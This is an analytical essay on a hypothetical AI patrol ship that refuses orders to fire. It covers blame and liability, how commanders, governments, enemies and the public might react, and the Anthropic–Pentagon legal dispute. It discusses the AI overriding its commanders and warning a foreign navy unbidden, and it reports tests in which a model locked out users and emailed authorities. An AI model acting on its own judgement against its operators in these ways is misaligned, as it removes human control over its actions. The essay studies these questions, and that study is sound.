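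Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine does harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make real decisions but cannot bear full responsibility for them. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because we owe it to the people we kill and to their families that somebody answers for the deaths.

This argument is weakest when applied to the officer. She can answer for her decision to send the machine, even though she does not control what it then chooses. If she knows that it may shoot people who are surrendering and sends it where people are likely to surrender, it is fair to blame her, even if she could not have predicted which people it would shoot. Sparrow's argument is stronger when she has good evidence that the machine is safe, as she might after 3,000 clean tests. But the result in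 that case may be a terrible accident with no culprit. Sparrow accepts that such accidents happen in every war, but objects to weapons that make them typical.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) likewise treats AI as the latest step in a long history of weapons, such as artillery and strategic bombers, that distance attackers from their victims. It argues that AI does not fundamentally change the moral structure governing force.

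Other writers question whether blaming a machine requires making it suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will make mistakes, so engineers should build them to recognise and respond to human blame. This would be useful, but it is closer to correction than to punishment. Retraining the patrol ship's language model might stop it from repeating a mistake, but a dead sailor's family would still want to know who put it on the ship.

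### Whether the refusal is the ship's own act

It would be harder to blame people for the ship's decision if that decision were truly its own. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) distinguishes two kinds of machine that people tend to confuse. An autonomous weapon, as he describes it, acts without oversight but within limits its makers set, however much it has learned. It is still an instrument of its operators' will, so they remain responsible for what it does. They may have to take the blame for actions they could not reasonably have predicted, which Bellaby considers a strong objection to such weapons. A weapon that *had autonomy*, by contrast, could reflect on its instructions and reject them. It could then be responsible for its own decisions, but it would be too unpredictable for any military to use.

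The patrol ship does not fit neatly into either group. Disagreeing with its commander isn't enough to make it autonomous, because Arkin's ethical governor also blocks orders, and it only looks up rules that people wrote. On Bellaby's account, the ship would also have to be able to question the principles it learned in training. A language model can write a criticism of its own principles when asked, but it is unclear whether this is the kind of reflection Bellaby means. Until someone shows that it is, it is safer to assume that the people who built and deployed the ship are responsible for the refusal.

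The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, even when it does the right thing, because it cannot take anything as a reason. Many people would object to sending a soldier who joined the army because he hates the enemy's race, even if he only ever killed lawful targets. An autonomous weapon has no hatred, but it has no good motive either, and Purves and colleagues think this counts against letting it decide who dies.

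They don't regard their objection as decisive, because a large enough improvement in how machines behave could outweigh it. They admit, for example, that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would in one respect be morally better than an ordinary mine, even though it would choose whom to kill without the right reasons. Heller (2023) goes further and argues that critics of autonomous weapons rely on an idealised human soldier who sees the world accurately and understands it rationally, whereas real soldiers also shoot out of fear or anger.

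The objection is also much weaker against a robot that declines to kill. If the patrol ship holds fire, the foreign sailors have no grounds to complain that it spared them without a proper reason. The ship's reasons matter mainly for predicting what it will do next.

Thomas Hellström's *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (2012) proposes the idea of autonomous power, the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions a machine can perform on its own. This avoids the question of whether a machine is truly autonomous. A landmine is fully autonomous once laid, but it has very little autonomous power, far less than the patrol ship, because it can only explode when something sets it off.

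Hellström treats moral responsibility as something people assign in varying degrees, as they already do with children and companies. He predicts they will assign more of it to machines with greater autonomous power, especially machines that learn. Two studies offer some support for this. In a 1995 study by Friedman and Millett, 21% of participants held a computer morally responsible for errors such as giving patients too much radiation. In a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds, people blamed a delivery robot more when it made more of its own decisions.

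These studies describe whom people blame, not who deserves it. A manufacturer would benefit if the public blamed the ship. Hellström recognizes this danger and suggests that designers could use such research to discourage people from wrongly holding robots responsible. His scale is more useful as a guide to what people should do before an accident. The more a ship can do on its own, the more carefully they should decide what to connect it to.

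### If the refusal costs 200 lives

If the patrol ship refuses to fire and the foreign vessel then sinks a ship with 200 people aboard, the foreign officers who ordered the attack are most responsible. This differs from Sparrow's case, in which the robot did the killing.

On the ship's own side, anyone who was careless could share the blame. For example, an officer might have placed the crewed ship where its survival depended on one robot that she knew sometimes refused orders, or an engineer might have hidden bad test results. The commander who gave the order to fire is the least likely to be at fault, since she tried to stop the attack.

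In the United States, the families would receive military death benefits without having to prove that anyone was at fault. They probably could not sue the government, because the Supreme Court decided in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that the government is not liable for injuries that arise from military service.

Suing the manufacturer would be difficult too. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter with a badly designed escape hatch. The Supreme Court ruled that military contractors are protected from claims about a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about.

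The first condition could be a problem for the patrol ship's maker, because "block any shot without a valid authorisation code" is a precise specification, but "refuse unethical orders" is not. A company that built a ship to the second specification would have made most of the important choices itself, and might have trouble claiming that it only built what the navy asked for. The third condition resembles Sparrow's point about programmers who disclose a weapon's limits, since in both cases an honest warning moves responsibility towards the buyer.

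Other people's families might have even less to rely on. Shany and Shereshevsky cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's proposal for a law of "war torts" to cover harm done by autonomous weapons. Her proposal is aimed at unlawful attacks, so it would do little for the families of people who died because a robot lawfully held its fire.

### If the refusal prevents a war

Purves and colleagues noticed that if nobody is to blame when a machine does wrong, there may also be nobody to praise when it does well. They called this a merit gap and thought it much less worrying than the lack of anyone to blame.

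The people who knowingly gave the ship the ability to refuse, and made sure it used that ability well, deserve credit. They risked their own side's safety for people they would never meet. If they only wanted a ship that followed orders, and the refusal was an accident of training, they were lucky and deserve little praise. A commander who could have overruled the ship but stopped to listen would also deserve some credit. The ship could deserve credit only if it met something like Bellaby's standard for autonomy.

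It may be impossible to tell whether there is anything to take credit for. In an earlier example, firing carried a 30% chance of war and holding fire a 5% chance. Suppose that any crisis that leads to war after the ship holds fire would also have led to war if it had fired. Out of 100 such crises, the refusal prevents war in 25. In another 70 there would have been no war either way, and in five there is war regardless. After a refusal followed by peace, the chance that the ship prevented a war is therefore

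25 / (25 + 70) ≈ 26%.

Even if the ship's estimates were perfect and peace followed, the refusal would be about three times as likely to have made no difference as to have prevented a war. An inquiry could more easily determine whether the refusal led to the deaths of the 200 sailors, because it could reconstruct whether a shot would have saved them.

### Foreseeing some override and answering for one

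Designers may know that ships of a certain design will sometimes refuse orders, but not when. Courts have faced part of the question of whether this makes the designers responsible for a particular refusal.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers had left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and it exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion, because anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on the lamps. It was enough to foresee the kind of harm without foreseeing exactly how it would happen.

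By that reasoning, designers cannot escape responsibility for a refusal just because they did not know which order the ship would refuse. But someone who foresees harm is not necessarily careless. A car manufacturer knows that some of its brakes will fail, and we blame it only if it accepted too many failures or ignored a reasonable way to prevent them.

Suppose the patrol ship's makers estimate that it will wrongly refuse one in 1,000 orders to fire. They tell the navy, which accepts that risk to get a ship that also refuses criminal orders. If the ship then wrongly refuses an order and 200 people die, the makers should have to explain how they arrived at the figure and why they thought the risk worth taking. If they were honest and the navy planned for refusals, perhaps nobody deserves blame for this one. But if they based the estimate on 3,000 tests that they knew were only 30 scenarios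 copied 100 times each, they misled the navy about the risk and deserve blame, even though the refusal itself surprised them.

An intervention is harder to excuse as a drawback of a useful feature, because the ship's own navy would not have agreed to one. Before 2025, the makers might fairly have said that they expected refusals but never imagined that the ship would warn a foreign navy. Since then, Anthropic has published tests in which its model locked users out of their systems and emailed the authorities, so a company that connects a language model to a warship's radio should expect that it might send a message nobody wants. The company could have limited the radio to a fixed list of messages. If it chose not to, it should answer for that choice, whatever the ship's reasons for sending the warning.

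## How commanders, governments, companies, enemies and the public would react

Nobody has yet reacted to a robot that tried to prevent a war by disobeying orders. The nearest evidence comes from how armed forces have treated officers who held back, from surveys, and from a lawsuit over AI that might not do everything the Pentagon wants.

### Two officers who held back

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites from a bunker near Moscow. The computers signaled that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and they would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

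He reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. He was right that the alarm was false. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellites' launch warning.

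Petrov's superiors praised him at first and talked of a reward. Then investigators reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date during the alarm, and he never received the reward. He believed honouring him would have meant blaming the influential people behind the faulty system. He soon left the army, and the public heard nothing about the incident until his former commander described it in the 1990s.

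Petrov is an imperfect precedent for the patrol ship. Judging the warning was his job, so he overruled a machine without disobeying an order. His superiors could also confirm within minutes that he was right, because no missiles arrived.

A British general's refusal of an order is closer to the patrol-ship case. In June 1999, at the end of the Kosovo war, Russian troops reached Pristina airport before NATO's did. NATO's supreme commander in Europe, the American general Wesley Clark, ordered Lieutenant General Mike Jackson to block the runway. Jackson refused, telling Clark he was not going to start the Third World War for him. The British government backed Jackson, who later became head of the British Army.

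How the two men were treated seems to have depended little on how well they reasoned. Petrov's judgement embarrassed powerful people, while Jackson had a government's support. If that is typical, a robot's refusal would be received better when its commander's superiors already doubt the order.

### Soldiers and commanders

A commander mainly needs to know what her forces will do, so she would mind a late refusal far more than an early one. The soldiers and sailors nearby want the robot to protect them, and may also want it to keep them out of a crime or a pointless war.

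Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty US troops in 2025. About four in five understood that they have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and only 9% said they would obey any order. But troops who knew the rule did not always apply it. When asked whether they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69% said yes, compared with 56% of those who had first been asked to think about the duty to disobey.

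Lin, Bekey and Abney worried in 2008 that robots which refuse orders might encourage human soldiers to refuse them too. If a survey question can reduce obedience by 13 percentage points, a warship that announces its refusal over the command network might reduce it further. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s also support this concern. In his best-known version, 26 of 40 people followed instructions to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks, up to the maximum. When two other apparent volunteers refused to go on, only four of 40 continued to the maximum. The people who refused were human, and nobody knows whether a robot's refusal would have as much influence.

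If a robot's refusal made human troops hesitate too, whether that was bad would depend on the order. People in a city would be glad if a bomber crew reconsidered attacking it, but a navy under attack would not want its gun crews to hesitate. Governments tend to see the danger of hesitation more readily than the danger of obedience. In November 2025, six members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence agencies released a video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders, and President Trump called it seditious.

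Commanders might also trust the robot too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too heavily, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, but a commander who has taken one short course on her ship's software may be the most likely to cancel a justified attack because the ship objected.

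Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, ran survey experiments with officers at American war colleges and found that they trusted AI weapons more when humans supervised them. Some officers approved of using the weapons even though they did not trust them. These officers would probably accept a robot that can refuse orders if they could overrule it, and reject one that could stop them from doing so, but this is a guess because the experiments did not ask about robots that disobey.

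### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government wants to decide for itself when to use its weapons, and it wants them to work when it does. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best evidence of how strongly a government may react when it thinks somebody else's values could interfere with that.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms of use allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these bans as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting,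 and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two bans, including one on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On weapons, the company was worried about Claude making mistakes rather than refusing to fight.

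Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it did not, he would label it a supply-chain risk, meaning a danger to national security, and cut it off from military work. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and obtain it without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

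Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

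Michael had also written the four-page memorandum that justified the label. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record connected that operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

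In a television interview that March, Michael said he did not want a company's policy preferences "baked into the model" through its constitution. This objection applies more directly to the patrol ship. A military can dispute or cancel a contract, but officers may not discover preferences in a model's weights until the model declines to do something.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws to label Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

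In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, and she found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them. One of her reasons was that the government kept discussing how to use Anthropic's next model, Mythos, which made little sense if it really feared sabotage.

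On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on the other label, which rests on a broader law passed in 2018. The majority read that law as covering the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, with no bad motive required. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They gave little weight to Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever.

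The rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on free speech. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the majority saw a contract dispute rather than the retaliation for Anthropic's views that Lin had found. In its opinion, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length, the majority notes that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 while the Pentagon gave it more work. The Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. That is a fair point about timing, but it does not explain why the Pentagon needed to label the company a security risk when it could have bought another model.

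Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that because "manipulate" appears in the 2018 law alongside words like "sabotage", it covers only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions the government dislikes.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

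### A contract term is not a machine's refusal

Public argument about the dispute often runs together several ways in which the Pentagon could find that Claude does not do what it wants:

| What stands in the way | Who decides | What happened in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A ban in the contract | The company, in advance | Anthropic banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |
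| Interference by the company | The company, during an operation | Michael feared this, but Lin found that Anthropic had no means of doing it |
| A refusal by the model | The model, as a result of its training | Claude declined some tasks for government users |

The two bans were promises by the customer. Lin found that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If an officer had broken the contract by connecting Claude Gov to a weapon, Claude might have refused because of its training, but it might equally have complied. Commercial Claude models readily marked targets in Vals AI's tests.

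The refusals on record were mundane. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped tasks for government users more than once (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

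The Pentagon never had to deal with a machine that defied a commander on principle, but the possibility influenced the court. The majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

This could cause legal trouble for a manufacturer that trains the patrol ship to refuse orders that would start an illegal war. On the majority's reading, the government could argue that the company has manipulated the ship to deny one of its functions, and the company's good reasons would be no defence. On Henderson's reading, the company would be safe if it told the navy what the ship would refuse, but not if it hid the behaviour. No court has considered such a ship. The company's simplest protection would be for the navy to ask for the refusals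 itself, since it could then hardly call them a risk imposed by its supplier.

### What companies would learn from it

A company that sells military AI wants to win contracts and avoid disasters and lawsuits. Since February 2026, the commercial incentive to accept the Pentagon's demands seems fairly clear. Anthropic says the label cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Hegseth had told its representatives that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

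A manufacturer that fears losing its contract over a refusal might train its models to refuse less, or avoid testing how often they refuse. Avoiding the tests would be worse for the navy, because the first person to encounter a refusal may then be a commander in a crisis.

The court docket lists a brief supporting Anthropic against the government from employees of OpenAI and Google, who filed it in a personal capacity. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed another, so at least some people who had run the armed forces did not see the company as a threat to them. Both groups supported Anthropic's position in the lawsuit, which does not mean they support robots that disobey.

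The government's continued interest in Mythos hints that officials may accept some risk of refusal if a machine is useful enough. The National Security Agency was reportedly deploying it in April, weeks after the president had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Similarly, a navy with no better ship might keep one that had disobeyed, change its training, and say as little as possible about the incident.

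### Britain, the United Nations and human control

Other governments have mostly talked about keeping humans in control. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the UK Prime Minister's Office, says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The proposal is about AI in general, not weapons in particular.

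Taken literally, Burnham's principle would rule out a ship that disables its own side's weapons. It less clearly rules out a patrol ship that openly refuses to fire, because humans still control every other weapon in the fleet and can switch the ship off. A person could even argue that refusal increases human control, because no attack takes place until somebody has looked at the order again. But a ship that no human can overrule would fit badly with the principle, even if all it did was refuse orders.

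In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The obvious purpose is to stop a machine from launching them. Such an agreement does not settle what should happen if a machine disobeys a human's order to launch.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty. In 2023 the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026, and in December 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3. But the main talks take place under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so a few states can block what most want, and in November 2026 the talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States are therefore free to choose whether to build ships that refuse orders, and no international rule requires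 them to tell one another what they chose.

### Would an enemy be reassured?

During a standoff in a strait, each side may shoot because it fears the other is about to. A robot known to refuse first strikes could reduce that fear.

Suppose the captain of the foreign vessel will fire if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the patrol ship is about to attack. He puts the chance at 20%, so he fires. Now suppose he learns that the ship refuses nine out of ten orders to strike first. The chance of an attack falls to 2%, and he waits. But he cannot see the ship's program, and its navy could have replaced the program that morning. If he thinks it is as likely as not that the refusals have been removed, the chance is

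(0.5 × 20%) + (0.5 × 2%) = 11%,

and he fires after all.

The ship's refusals would reassure an enemy only if he could check them. Nobody can inspect a model's weights by satellite, the way navies count an enemy's ships. If the ship's owners let foreign inspectors test the model, the inspectors would also learn which situations make it hold fire.

An enemy that wants to attack could use that to choose a trick that works, such as approaching as if on a routine patrol. The laws of war forbid a force to kill or capture its enemies by pretending to surrender or posing as civilians, but they allow ordinary deception about its plans. A state that is ready to start a war may not care much about breaking these laws anyway.

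Human crews under strict rules of engagement have the same weakness, and enemies already exploit it by placing military equipment near civilians. The weakness is worse in robots in one way, because a trick that works on one ship may work on every copy. The navy could correct every copy at once, but only after the first loss.

The navy can avoid part of this problem by limiting what the ship refuses to do. If the ship will not fire first but reliably fires back, an enemy gains only the first shot and must still expect retaliation. A ship that might also refuse to return fire invites attack. This favours a narrow, publicly known rule over general moral judgement, because an enemy would have good reason to test the limits of that judgement.

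All of this is conjecture, since no state has faced such a robot. A wargame run by the research organisation RAND, which Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues described in 2020, gives some indirect evidence. The speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended, and the researchers thought machines would be worse than people at understanding signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. A ship that paused before a first strike might help with the speed problem, but it would still have to recognise a peaceful signal and tell it from a false one.

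### The public and the campaigners

In a 2020–21 Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 62% of respondents across 28 countries opposed the use of autonomous weapons and 21% supported it. Of those opposed, 66% said machines should not be allowed to kill, and 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable.

A campaign group commissioned that poll, and people answer differently when the question is worded differently. In a 2016 experiment, Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to support autonomous weapons when he told them the weapons would protect US troops or that other countries were developing them. Pollsters don't seem to have asked about a ship that refuses orders, but opinion about one might be just as changeable.

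*AI in the Sky* (2019), by Bertram Malle and colleagues, comes close to this case. They told participants that a human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone had to decide whether to launch a drone strike on a terrorist compound that would endanger a child. More than 80% of those willing to judge the machines morally thought the strike should go ahead, whoever was deciding. Participants blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but this difference was much smaller for the machines. Malle and colleagues suggest that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, which can justify obedience, and do not see machines in the same way.

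If so, the public might forgive the patrol ship for refusing more easily than it would forgive a captain. The public might also be less forgiving if the ship obeyed a terrible order, because "it was following orders" would sound like a weak excuse when the ship could have refused.

Amnesty International, which wants a treaty against these weapons, objects that they cannot refuse illegal orders. The patrol ship can, but it would not satisfy the people in the Ipsos poll who think that no machine should decide to kill, because it still decides to kill when it obeys an order to attack. Campaigners may also suspect that a government would advertise its robots' ability to refuse orders to make the robots acceptable, and then remove that ability when it became inconvenient.

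The computer scientist Ognjen Arandjelović takes the less common view that autonomous weapons could serve peace. The patrol ship might do so by refusing to start wars that a human crew would have started. But a side that uses robots loses fewer of its own people in war, so its government may start more wars. If robots led a government to attempt three wars instead of two, they would have to stop one of the three just to leave the number unchanged, and they would have to do so against the wishes of the government that programmed them. Arandjelović's hope is therefore more plausible for robots that answer to several states, for example in a peacekeeping force, than for one navy's warships.

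### Judging a refusal by what happened next

People tend to judge a decision by its result, even when the person who made it could not have known the result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in 1988 by asking students to rate decisions such as whether to operate on a patient. The students rated the same decision, made with the same information, higher when the patient did well.

Navies also seem to punish officers more for holding fire than for firing by mistake. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship had not fired at the jet, and 37 of its crew died. The navy removed the captain from command and reprimanded him. It then gave its ships in the Gulf more freedom to shoot first. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter, killing 290 people. The captain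 kept his command and later received a medal for his service in that role. Investigators also criticized how the Stark was prepared, so the two cases are not directly comparable, but an officer who studied them would not conclude that holding fire is safer for their career.

A robot that held fire would build up a record that looked worse than it was. By the earlier estimates for the patrol ship, the public would see about ten sunken ships and five wars after 100 refusals, but would not see the 25 or so wars the refusals prevented. News coverage of the refusals would be negative even though they would have saved a great many lives.

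People could establish that Petrov was right about the missiles, but not that he prevented a war, because the Soviet leaders might have waited for the radar even if he had reported an attack. The patrol ship's owners would know even less. If the foreign vessel sailed away, some of them would say the ship had saved them from a war and others would say it had let an enemy escape, and the vessel's departure would not show who was right.
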